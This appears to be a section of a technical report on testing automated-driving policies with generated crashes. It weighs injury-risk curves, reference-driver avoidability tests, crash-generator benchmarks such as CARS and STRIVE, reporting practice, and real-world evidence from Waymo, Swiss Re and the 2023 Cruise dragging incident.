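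### Why the choice of curve matters

An injury curve applies only to the kinds of crash in its data. The American records cover crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, so they leave out many harmless bumps. As a result, Wang's frontal curve gives an 18% chance of at least a minor injury even when delta-v is zero. Wang also warns that the data exclude injuries in vehicles more than ten years old and that many records lack a delta-v.

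Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, measured the effect of such gaps using German records that include only crashes with a suspected injury. They estimated how many crashes without injuries were missing and corrected for them. For a car hit on the occupant's side, the estimated risk of MAIS3+ injury reached 10% when the striking car was travelling at 140 km/h before the correction and at about 70 km/h after it. This is probably because the original data overstated the risk at low speeds, which made the fitted curve too flat and understated the risk at high speeds.

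A simulator records every contact, including those that police and crash investigators would never see, so the corrected kind of curve suits generated crashes better. The one by Lubbe and colleagues covers belted front-seat occupants of modern cars that performed well in crash tests, so it would underestimate injury risk in older cars and for people without seat belts.

### Avoidable harm in an unavoidable crash

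In the cut-in example, braking lowers the risk of injury even when it comes too late to prevent contact. The table assumes the vehicles have equal mass and uses Wang's frontal curves, since the front of the ego vehicle takes the impact.

| Response | Closing speed at impact | Delta-v | At least minor injury | MAIS3+ injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking, any gap | 8 m/s | 4 m/s | 33% | 0.40% |
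| 12 m gap, Japanese reference driver | 4.6 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 26% | 0.22% |
| 3.5 m gap, braking at once at 8 m/s² | 2.8 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 23% | 0.16% |

The percentages are probably too high, especially in the lower rows, because the curves never fall to zero, and the percentages therefore understate the relative benefit of braking. The energy available to crush the two cars grows with the square of the closing speed, so braking immediately after the cut-in at 3.5 m removes seven-eighths of that energy.

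A tester can express the difference as avoidable harm:

avoidable harm = p(impact with the policy driving) − p(impact with the reference driver driving).

Here p is the probability of serious injury, read from the curve. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the last term is zero and the whole risk counts as avoidable. For the cut-in at 12 m, the measure includes 0.18 percentage points of avoidable risk that a yes-or-no test would leave out.

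The result depends on the reference driver, as avoidability does. At 3.5 m, the Japanese driver's delays last longer than the 0.44 seconds before impact, so that driver also hits the other car at 8 m/s and the avoidable harm is zero. If the reference driver instead brakes at once, the avoidable harm is 0.24 percentage points, a reduction that is physically possible but that no careful person could achieve.

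Failing to brake adds much more injury risk on a fast road. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the car ahead changes lanes to reveal a stopped car, this time 80 m away. The Japanese reference driver brakes too late to stop and hits the stopped car at about 14.4 m/s. A policy that does nothing hits it at 30 m/s. If the cars have equal masses, the probability of serious injury for someone in the ego vehicle is 1.3% with the reference driver and 17.6% with the policy. Under a braking-only avoidability test, the policy's crash would not count as a failure, even though not braking made serious injury about 14 times as likely.

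### How current evaluations treat severity

Rempe and colleagues report collision speeds for their crash generator STRIVE, but its search does not account for severity, so a light touch meets its goal as well as a violent impact does. Estimating how likely people are to be hurt requires the masses involved and the type of crash as well as the collision speed.

The crash generator CARS sorts its crashes into Easy, Medium and Hard, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a severity scale. The tiers are based on how hard the Fuzzy Safety Model, a reference driver that brakes in proportion to danger, would need to brake in the encounter. A crash is Hard if the model's score for immediate danger is at least 0.9. Otherwise, it is Easy if the model's score for a possible sudden stop by the other car is at most 0.85, and Medium if that score is higher.

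At the moment the other car enters the lane, the cut-ins at 20 m and 12 m are Medium by these thresholds, and the one at 3.5 m is Hard. A policy that never brakes hits the other car at 8 m/s in all three, so the injury risk is the same. An Easy encounter can also end in the worst crash. For example, comfortable braking is enough to avoid a stationary car that is visible from far away, but a policy that fails to notice the car may hit it at full speed.

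Xiao and colleagues use a diversity score to summarise how crashes are spread across the tiers. CARS scored 0.798 and a variant with a simpler trajectory generator scored 0.797, although the reference driver could have avoided 88.7% of the crashes from CARS and only 45.2% of those from the variant. The score measures how much the encounters vary in difficulty, but not how many people would be hurt, and all the road users in the evaluation were vehicles.

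In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues give a half score for some at-fault collisions with objects rather than road users. This accounts for severity only crudely, because it ignores speed and gives the same score for knocking over a traffic cone as for driving into a barrier. Hitting an object can also be more dangerous to the ego vehicle's occupants than hitting another car. Lubbe and colleagues found that the risk of an injury of at least moderate severity (MAIS2+) reached 10% at an impact speed of 20 km/h in frontal crashes with objects, but at 25 km/h in head-on crashes between cars.

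Waymo uses injury curves directly. In its collision avoidance testing, Kusano and colleagues calculate the probability of MAIS3+ injury for each person or vehicle involved. They use a model of the impact for crashes between vehicles, and impact speed for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A crash counts as a serious-injury event if the probability reaches these thresholds:

| Road user | Threshold for a serious-injury event |
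|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 5% |
| Child pedestrians | 1.5% |
| Other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | 10% |

Waymo's system must do at least as well as its reference driver on both the number of collisions and the number of serious-injury events. It must do so within each group of similar conflicts, so good results with cars cannot compensate for bad ones with pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the system met this standard in over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. They did not weight the scenarios by exposure, so the totals do not estimate injuries per kilometre.

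A threshold ignores differences in risk between crashes on the same side of it. On Wang's frontal curve, the risk reaches 5% when two equal cars close at about 22 m/s, though Waymo's own injury model may give a different figure. None of the cut-in crashes comes close to that speed, so after the cut-in at 3.5 m, a policy that did nothing and one that braked at once would each have one collision and no serious-injury event. But in the example with the stopped car, the policy's risk of 17.6% is above the threshold and the reference driver's 1.3% is below it, so the test would record the policy's failure.

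*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses a finer scale, sorting collisions from Waymo's road testing, including simulated ones, into four classes by delta-v and the direction of the force. The classes range from no expected injury to possible critical injury, and the lowest injury class starts at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury. Such classes account for minor crashes, but Kusano and colleagues point out that data on minor and moderate injuries are scarcer and of poorer quality than data on serious ones.

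### What weighting can hide

A low weight can hide a defect that would be fatal at another speed. When a policy fails to brake behind a slower car of equal mass, an occupant of the ego vehicle has a 0.4% risk of serious injury at a closing speed of 8 m/s, 1.7% at 16 m/s and 17.6% at 30 m/s. If the search found only the slow version, the weighted total would make the defect look trivial. Testers can guard against this by grouping crashes by cause before weighting them. They can then rerun one crash from each group at higher speeds that the policy could meet on its roads, and use those results as well to rank the defect.

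Simulated impact speeds are also uncertain, and small timing errors can change them substantially. In the 12 m cut-in, the Japanese driver's impact speed is 4.6 m/s, but it would be 3.0 m/s if the brakes acted 0.1 seconds earlier and 5.8 m/s if they acted 0.1 seconds later. Waymo compared its simulator with about 70 test-track scenarios that used soft mannequins. Kusano and colleagues required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track and, in most cases, to place the vehicle at or ahead of its real position. These checks make the collision count conservative, but they do not show that the simulated impact speeds were accurate.

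The injury curve adds error because investigators usually reconstruct delta-v after a crash instead of measuring it. Wang warns that the estimates are less reliable for rollovers, sideswipes and impacts with narrow objects. But at low speeds, the frontal curve is fairly insensitive to errors in speed. An error of 1 m/s in the closing speed between equal cars changes the estimated risk of serious injury by about 20%, which matters little when the policies being compared differ by a factor of 14. A tester can use the weights to identify large differences in harm. When the estimates for crashes are close, the tester can report a range instead of ranking them.

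The weights include judgements about whose injury counts, which is the hardest objection to them. Under Waymo's thresholds, a 7% risk of serious injury counts as a serious-injury event for someone in a car but not for an adult pedestrian. The threshold is lower for children because Waymo's injury curves did not account for a pedestrian's age, and the lower part of a vehicle is more likely to strike a child. Waymo also compares its system with a faster reference driver in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which partly offsets the higher threshold.

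For car occupants too, an injury-risk curve for the average person understates the danger to older people. Lubbe and colleagues cite a study of head-on crashes in which the risk of at least moderate injury reached 50% at an impact speed of 62 km/h for people over 65 and 82 km/h for younger people.

A tester also has to decide whether to count injuries to people outside the ego vehicle. If only its occupants count, making the ego vehicle heavier improves its score, because more of the delta-v falls on the other car. Counting everyone in the collision can still miss people hurt as a result of the ego vehicle's response. Kusano and colleagues exclude later conflicts with road users who were not part of the original conflict, such as a driver who runs into the ego vehicle after it stops.

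A plain collision count also involves a judgement about weights, since it gives a dented bumper and a dead pedestrian the same importance. If testers publish the number of crashes for each type of road user and injury level alongside any weighted total, readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate it, for example to make a child's injury count for more.

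## How the choice of test changes the measured failure rate

The tests described so far can classify the same crash differently. The table below applies them to the three cut-ins, in which the policy never brakes and hits the other car at 8 m/s. "Yes" means the test counts the crash against the policy or at least does not exclude it. Reaction times are measured from when the other car reaches the lane line, and braking reaches full force immediately.

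| Test | 20 m | 12 m | 3.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on the adversary's motion, with a 3-second lane change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search that knows the future and can slow down 4 s early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Braking at once at 8 m/s² | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stopping-distance rule, counting only cars in the ego lane | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping-distance rule, counting the next lane too | No | No | No |
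| Japanese reference driver | Yes | No | No |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN cut-in rule for automated systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contact rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RSS, basic response | No | No | No |
| RSS with a duty to escape | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSS with a duty to escape after 1 s | Yes | No | No |
| Safe-distance filter on the adversary | No | No | No |
| Cut-off at one cut-in per million km (invented frequencies) | Yes | Yes | No |

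Depending on the test, anywhere from zero to three of the same three crashes count as failures. Even the crash at 20 m, where the policy did nothing for 2.5 seconds, does not count as a failure under four tests: both versions of the stopping-distance rule, the basic RSS response and the safe-distance filter.

The table leaves out the rule for near misses because all three cases end in contact, and injury weighting because it gives a number instead of a verdict.

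The Japanese and fuzzy drivers disagree only about the crash at 12 m. If each crash counts once, that disagreement moves the share of crashes that count as failures from one third to two thirds. If the tester weights the crashes by the invented frequencies, the share moves only from 90.8% to 99.9%, because most of the risk comes from the cut-in at 20 m.

### Three reference drivers and 408 crashes

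Xiao and colleagues measured the size of such disagreements on large sets of generated crashes. In their generator, CARS, a classifier repeatedly scores the surrounding cars using 13 quantities, such as distance and closing speed, and selects the most likely adversary. Another car becomes the adversary only after it has scored highest for five steps in a row, which happened in 12% to 16% of runs. A diffusion model generates the adversary's movements, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to make the adversary close in on the ego vehicle and hit it.

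The CARS paper describes the method as aiming for crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. However, the published reward has terms only for approaching the ego vehicle, hitting it and doing so quickly. The reference drivers are used only after training, so training did not directly optimise CARS for the test used to evaluate it.

For each crash, the program replays the adversary's path unchanged and keeps the ego vehicle on the path it originally took. Only the ego vehicle's speed changes, according to

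v(t) = max(0, v_orig(t) − Δv(t)),

where v_orig is the recorded speed and Δv adds up all the braking that the reference driver has applied so far. If the vehicles no longer collide, the crash counts as attributable to the policy.

This formula subtracts the reference driver's braking from a speed that already includes the policy's own braking. If the policy was slowing at 3 m/s² and the fuzzy driver brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle in the rerun slows at 9 m/s². Crashes in which the policy braked too late or too gently may therefore look more avoidable than they were. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many crashes this affects.

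The table gives the attribution rates on nuScenes, the set of urban recordings. RSS is a third reference driver here, not a rule for assigning blame. The crash counts for the other generators are calculated from the published rates and the number of crashes the fuzzy driver avoided.

| Generator | Crashes | Fuzzy driver | Japanese driver | RSS driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | About 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
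| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT | About 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| CARS, simpler variant | 62 | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |

SafeSim's identical figures look reassuring, but with so few crashes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 62%.

For CARS, Xiao and colleagues also report that 73.8% of the crashes are avoided by all three drivers and 2.2% by none. Together with each driver's separate rate, these figures are enough to work out how the 408 crashes divide by the number of drivers that avoid them.

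| Reference drivers that avoid the crash | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 301 | 73.8% |
| Two | 82 | 20.1% |
| One | 16 | 3.9% |
| None | 9 | 2.2% |

The failure rate is 73.8% if a crash counts as a failure only when all three drivers avoid it, and 97.8% if it counts when any of them does. In about 60 of the 98 disputed crashes, only the Japanese driver still crashes. This is probably because of its longer delay, which also determines the outcome of the cut-in at 12 m. That explanation can't be confirmed from the paper, which gives the parameters of the fuzzy driver but not those of the other two.

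Xiao and colleagues argue that the 88.7% attribution rate is a lower limit on the share of avoidable crashes. Any crash the fuzzy driver avoids by braking was avoidable, and different braking or steering might have prevented some of the others. The argument is sound as long as the rerun uses only braking that the car could perform. In some crashes, the combined braking described above could exceed what the car can do.

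### Other planners and other roads

Xiao and colleagues then used the same adversary, without further training, against two other planners and on two other sets of recordings, AD4CHE (Chinese highway traffic) and RounD (traffic at a German roundabout).

| Setting | Fuzzy driver | Japanese driver | RSS driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, original planner | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| nuScenes, simpler diffusion planner | 87.8% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
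| nuScenes, CTG planner | 86.0% | 80.0% | 92.4% |
| Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

Changing the planner hardly changes the attribution rate. That supports the claim that CARS does not depend on one planner, but it also shows that the rate is a poor measure of how well a policy drives. It is the share of crashes that are attributable, so a policy that crashes half as often can have the same rate. The three planners' rates are based on about 408, 180 and 315 crashes, and the main results table does not report collision rates. To compare policies, a tester needs the number of attributable crashes per scene attempted.

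Changing the road matters much more. The fuzzy driver could not avoid 42.5% of the crashes at the roundabout, compared with 11.3% in the urban recordings. Part of this gap arises because the fuzzy driver cannot steer, so the gap is weak evidence that the roundabout crashes are less informative about the policy.

The Japanese driver is also further from its original setting. Xiao and colleagues cite the 2020 edition of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) framework for this driver. According to JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2025), the association extended the traffic scenarios from limited-access highways to ordinary roads in 2022, and added pedestrians, cyclists and blind spots in December 2025.

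### Why STRIVE's crashes can be 7% or over 80% avoidable

The 7.3% attribution rate for STRIVE is compatible with the result from Rempe and colleagues, whose search found an escape in over 80% of the crashes their generator produced. Each figure is a lower limit on the share of crashes that some driving could have prevented, because a search can overlook an escape and a driver who only brakes cannot use one that requires steering.

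The two tests also allow very different driving, because STRIVE's search is given the other cars' movements in advance, whereas the fuzzy driver can brake only after it detects the danger.

The type of crash can make this difference larger. Head-on crashes were the most common type in Rempe and colleagues' experiments. When an oncoming car drives into the ego vehicle's lane and stays there, braking only changes where the two cars meet, but moving aside can prevent the crash. Braking also doesn't help when a car approaches from behind. Xiao and colleagues do not break down STRIVE's crashes by type, so this explanation is likely but unmeasured.

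Rempe and colleagues tested a replayed human driver and a rule-based planner, while Xiao and colleagues used a diffusion planner. STRIVE adapts its crashes to the system it attacks, so the two studies also judged different crashes.

For these reasons, multiplying 86.8% by 7.3%, which gives 6.3%, does not give the share of crashes that pass both tests. The 7.3% is already a share of all the STRIVE crashes in its study, not just of those for which a search had found an escape. Any crash that realistic braking avoids is one that some driving avoids, so also requiring a search to find an escape should remove hardly any of the crashes that pass the braking test.

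Percentages can be multiplied when each is a share of what the previous step left. Rempe and colleagues caused a crash with the rule-based planner in 27.4% of the scenes they attacked and found an escape in 86.8% of those crashes, so 23.8% of the attacked scenes produced a crash with a known escape.

As with the motion limits, the comparison between generators comes from the team that built the winning one and ran its rivals. Xiao and colleagues repeated the CARS runs with seven random seeds and found the main results stable, but another team might still get different figures for the rivals. They have published their code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. The gap between 88.7% and 7.3% is probably too large for tuning alone to explain, though its exact size is unreliable.

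### When the ranking of generators changes

CARS ranks first under all three reference drivers, followed by SafeSim, Bezier-CAT and STRIVE. The rank of the simpler CARS variant, which generates a narrower range of movements, depends on the reference driver. It ranks just above SafeSim with the fuzzy driver, clearly above it with the RSS driver, and below both SafeSim and Bezier-CAT with the Japanese driver.

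The variant produced only 62 crashes, so some of these differences are too small to matter. But its lead over Bezier-CAT is 24 percentage points with the fuzzy driver and disappears with the Japanese one. Switching from the fuzzy driver to the Japanese one also lowers the rate for CARS by 9 points and raises it for Bezier-CAT by 15, so neither driver is stricter on every kind of crash. The fuzzy driver's check on the other car's sideways movement may explain why it avoids fewer of Bezier-CAT's violent interceptions.

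The choice of driver model can reverse a ranking of crash generators. Suppose generator A produces 100 cut-in crashes, 10 at 20 m, 80 at 12 m and 10 at 3.5 m, and generator B produces 50 at 20 m and 50 at 3.5 m. The fuzzy driver avoids 90% of A's crashes and 50% of B's, while the Japanese driver avoids 10% of A's and 50% of B's. A tester who used only one driver model would wrongly conclude that one generator is better in general. The generators differ in how many borderline crashes they produce, here the 12 m cut-ins that only the fuzzy driver avoids.

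The denominator can also change how generators rank. The generator built by Ghazal and colleagues had a higher collision rate per scenario than PAFOT, but PAFOT found more crashes per hour of simulated driving, 179 compared with 136. At the higher of the two speed settings, PAFOT found about 162 crashes an hour and the other generator about 128. If only crashes that were avoidable under the stopping-distance rule are counted, each generator found about 50 an hour.

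### Foreseeable and preventable crashes

The UN regulation's phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" covers likelihood and avoidability. ISO 34502, an international standard (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2022), includes both in its procedure for evaluating automated driving.

*New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, 2022) outlines the steps of the evaluation. The developer sets a safety target, such as surpassing a competent driver, and then a range of situations to test, such as the speeds of other vehicles. The developer identifies the critical scenarios within that range and tests the system in them. If the system misses the target, the developer reviews it and repeats the steps.

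The test range corresponds to what is foreseeable, and the competent driver to what is preventable. Crossing the two gives four groups of crashes.

| | The reference driver avoids the crash | The reference driver crashes too |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the test range | Foreseeable and preventable: the system should have avoided it | Foreseeable but not preventable: the system may still be able to reduce the harm |
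| Outside the test range | Preventable but not foreseeable: a possible defect in a very rare situation | Neither: little evidence about the system |

A crash with a car that is reversing slowly along a motorway and is visible from 300 m away would be preventable but hardly foreseeable. The regulation's wording covers only crashes that are both foreseeable and preventable.

The cut-in at 12 m can fall into any of the four groups, depending on the frequency limit and the driver model. With the invented frequencies, it happens ten times per million kilometres. The crash is therefore foreseeable if the limit is one per million kilometres, but not if the limit is 20. In both cases, the crash is preventable by the fuzzy driver but not by the Japanese one. The scheme makes both choices visible, but the tester still has to make them.

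In the standard's procedure, the developer chooses the test range before running the tests. A tester searching for crashes is tempted to choose it afterward, because they find each crash before asking whether anyone could have foreseen it. Setting the range in advance prevents the tester from excluding inconvenient crashes one at a time.

The standard also covers only limited-access highways, according to BSI, the British standards body. A tester can use its four groups for city streets and roundabouts, but needs another source for the range and the reference driver.

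### Reporting the result

A report should first give the number of scenes the search attempted, the number of runs of each scene and the number of crashes. Rempe and colleagues started from 1,200 recorded sequences and kept fewer than 500 that looked likely to produce a useful collision. Their 27.4% collision rate for the rule-based planner is a percentage of the smaller set. The search produced a crash in less than 12% of all 1,200 sequences.

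When a test runs each scenario more than once, the failure rate depends on how the runs are counted. Tran and colleagues ran the driving system Autoware three times in each of 24 U-turn scenarios that their reference driver could survive. Autoware crashed at least once in 4 scenarios (16.7%) and in all three runs of 2 scenarios (8.3%). Across all 72 runs, it crashed in 9 (12.5%). All three percentages are correct, so a report has to state which one it uses.

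The tester then lists the filters in the order they were applied, with the number of crashes each one removed. When every filter tests each crash separately, the order changes how many crashes each filter removes but not which crashes remain. In the three cut-ins, the Japanese driver filter removes two crashes if it comes first, and the cut-off at one per million kilometres then removes none. If the cut-off comes first, each removes one.

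Filters inside the generator can also change the measured failure rate. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its generator succeeded in 92.60% of attacks on a replayed ego vehicle, and in 92.40% when the scenes had to obey traffic rules and physical limits. This small drop may understate the filters' effect, because the generator already uses those limits to discard scenes while it searches. The paper also warns that crashes involving several vehicles can inflate a success rate when it is unclear which vehicle caused them, so KG-ASG allows only one adversary to hit the ego vehicle.

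Each percentage should be reported with its denominator. For CARS, the fuzzy driver avoids 362 of 408 crashes, and in 352 of those 362 the adversary broke no motion limit. Those 352 are 97.2% of the avoided crashes but 86.3% of all crashes, and a reader could mistake 97.2% for the share of all crashes.

A tester who uses a reference driver should state what event starts the reaction, how long the delay is, how hard the driver brakes, how the braking builds up, and whether the driver can steer. The tester should also state where the rerun starts, whether the adversary can react, and whether the policy's own braking stays in the rerun. The last item matters because readers could find the problem with the combined braking in CARS only because the paper included its formula.

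The tester should list the crashes on which the tests disagree separately. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting disagreements instead of reducing the results to one failure rate.

| Item | CARS on nuScenes |
|---|---|
| Raw crashes | 408 |
| Removed because the fuzzy driver also crashes | 46 |
| Removed because the adversary broke a motion limit | 10 |
| Remaining | 352, or 86.3% of 408 |
| Avoided by all three reference drivers | 301, or 73.8% of 408 |
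| Disputed between the reference drivers | 98, or 24.0% of 408 |
| Avoided by none | 9, or 2.2% of 408 |
| Parameters published | Fuzzy driver only |

The three rows on agreement cover all 408 crashes, including the 10 that broke a motion limit, because the paper does not give the overlap after that filter. The 98 disputed crashes are a sensible place to start a manual review, since a viewer may be able to tell whether the policy or the reference driver reacted late.

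## Which failures should count against deployment

The earlier tests establish whether a generated crash could happen, who could have avoided it, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The tester still has to decide which crashes should keep a vehicle off the road, and that depends partly on the disputed question of whether an automated vehicle should be held responsible for crashes that other people start.

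### Judging a system on what it controls

One side holds that a test should measure only what the system controls. This is why Li and colleagues don't blame a policy for a crash with a driver who ignored a stop sign.

In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) turned crash reports into simulated scenes. Companies that operate automated vehicles file these reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Parashar and Fan considered some rear-end collisions irrelevant to testing a policy because the other driver's negligence had caused them, so they used a language model to write plausible alternatives. This gives a developer cleaner tests, but it also removes evidence of how the policy copes with negligent drivers.

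Counting every crash can also reward timid driving. Suppose a developer had to prevent every collision after a cut-in at 3.5 m, using a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². The closing speed v would have to satisfy

0.35v + v² / (2 × 8) ≤ 3.5 m,

which limits it to about 5.2 m/s. A car passing a stationary queue in the next lane would have to slow to 19 km/h in case someone pulled out. On a motorway, that would hold up traffic and put the car itself at risk from behind.

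### Counting other people's mistakes

The other side replies that safe driving consists largely of avoiding other people's mistakes. Kusano and colleagues describe Waymo's collision avoidance tests, in which another road user starts every conflict. A company that expected to answer only for its own errors would have little reason to run such tests. People in a crash are also injured just as badly whoever is at fault.

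A rule that counts only at-fault crashes can miss a policy that makes other drivers more likely to hit it. Suppose, with invented figures, that over the same distance policy A causes 4 crashes and other drivers hit it 6 times. Policy B causes 2 crashes, but other drivers hit it 18 times because it brakes unpredictably. B has half as many at-fault crashes as A but twice as many in total.

The two sides are partly arguing about different comparisons. When a fleet drives on public roads, counting every crash is fair because the human record also includes crashes that others caused. A generated crash has no such baseline, since the search chose the other driver's mistake because it led to a collision. Putting the reference driver in the same situation provides one. Other people's errors then count against the vehicle only to the extent that a careful driver would have handled them.

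### How companies and insurers measure deployed fleets

In September 2026, Waymo published a comparison with human drivers covering more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. Counting crashes regardless of fault, its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

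Waymo puts the overall difference at 841 injury crashes. If that is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's vehicles had about 185. The company's statement that 841 people avoided injury assumes one injured person per crash.

The insurance company Swiss Re used liability claims instead, in a study with Waymo. *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims and 88% fewer property-damage claims over 25 million miles. The study counted two bodily-injury claims, compared with the 26 expected from its human benchmark.

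| | Waymo's crash comparison | Swiss Re's claims study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Over 270 million miles | 25 million miles |
| What it counts | Injury crashes, whoever caused them | Liability claims made against the vehicle's side |
| Main result | 82% fewer | 92% fewer for bodily injury |
| Would it detect a vehicle that others often hit? | Yes | Mostly not |

Insurers pay liability claims when their customer is responsible or agrees to settle, so the claims study is closer to a count of at-fault crashes. It would largely miss policy B's problem, which the crash comparison would detect. If other drivers caused many of the remaining crashes, we would expect claims to fall more than crashes. But the two studies cover different periods and distances, so the gap between 82% and 92% does not measure the share that others caused.

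Some of the most impressive figures also depend on very few events. For the 220 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, or 47 fewer. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. If the count of 3 varies only by chance, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%. The two bodily-injury claims in Swiss Re's study give an interval of about 72% to 99%. Both intervals favour Waymo even at their lower ends.

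Deaths are harder to assess. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet with an average death rate would have about three in 270 million miles. Even if a fleet had no deaths over that distance, we could not be very confident that its death rate was well below average.

Independent criticism is less developed than Waymo's own analysis. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* mentions safety advocates who question how the company presents its technology to the public.

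The comparison is also limited because its benchmark is the average human crash rate in the same areas, a lower standard than that of a careful and competent driver. The record also covers software that has already been on the road. Waymo is fitting its sixth-generation system to new vehicles, while the car in the Santa Monica collision ran the fifth. Waymo calls the crash data a retrospective validation in its safety hub and assesses readiness for release separately.

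### Cruise and the second movement

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why a test should not end at the first impact. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph.

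Another driver started the emergency, so a fault rule would probably have cleared the Cruise car of blame for the first impact. Driving on with a person underneath was the more serious failure, and it was entirely under the software's control. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision.

Most tests for generated crashes could not find this failure, because they judge the driving before or at first contact. BehaviorBench ends the run at first contact. A tester can let the simulation continue and check whether the ego vehicle stays still when someone may be underneath it or close by. Injury curves based on impact speed would still underestimate the harm, because they have no term for dragging.

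Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. If a release decision relies on the developer's own classification of crashes, someone other than the developer needs to be able to check the recordings.

Detecting something under the car before setting off also matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) describes a Waymo car that killed a cat in San Francisco. The cat had been under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car, trying to lure it out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong.

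### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, she was crossing midblock in a school zone. Waymo said she ran out from behind a tall SUV and suffered minor injuries.

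The company also said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It claimed that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The claimed difference is plausible. If both drivers start at 17 mph and brake at 8 m/s², the Waymo car needs about 3.2 m of braking to reach 6 mph, and the human needs about 1.2 m to reach 14 mph. The human starts braking 2 m later, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. An automated system could easily respond that much sooner than a person.

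But the human driver in the comparison appears to start at the same speed as the Waymo car. NHTSA (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby during the school's drop-off hours. A careful driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared.

Suppose the attentive driver in Waymo's claim approaches at 12 mph (5.4 m/s) instead of 17 mph (7.6 m/s), and the girl appears at the same distance. If the delay before braking is t seconds, that distance is

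7.6t + 1.2 m,

and the slower driver needs

5.4t + 1.8 m

to stop. The slower driver stops in time if t is more than about 0.3 seconds, as it would be for almost any person. The same driver who would have hit the girl at 14 mph would therefore not have hit her at all after approaching 5 mph more slowly.

This calculation shows that Waymo's claim concerns the emergency response and leaves open whether the speed was right for that street, though it doesn't show that a careful driver would have been travelling at 12 mph. Reruns with a short and a long rewind would test the two questions separately.

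NHTSA responded to the collision by opening a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. The NTSB published its account on 3 March 2026 and warned that the information could change. Neither agency seems to have published a final finding by early November.

### Offences that cause no crash

Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in crash statistics. *The Machine Record's NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) describes Waymo vehicles that drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

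Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing corrective software by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covered 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) also reports.

A near-miss rule based on time to collision would not flag a car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, so a tester needs a separate check for traffic rules that protect people the vehicle may not be able to see. The case is also a reason to repeat the whole test after a repair, because a developer can sincerely believe a fix has worked when it has not.

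### What the law asks in late 2026

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use improves road safety overall. Checking the first aim requires a reference driver, and checking the second requires a count of all crashes. The complete authorisation scheme is not yet in place, and the government's 2025 timetable put full implementation in the second half of 2027.

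The European Commission's (2022) rules for approving fully automated vehicles before sale include an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, regardless of who is to blame. At an average speed of 30 km/h, that is one death per 300 million km, or about 186 million miles. Waymo's 270 million miles would hardly be enough to check whether a fleet meets this limit.

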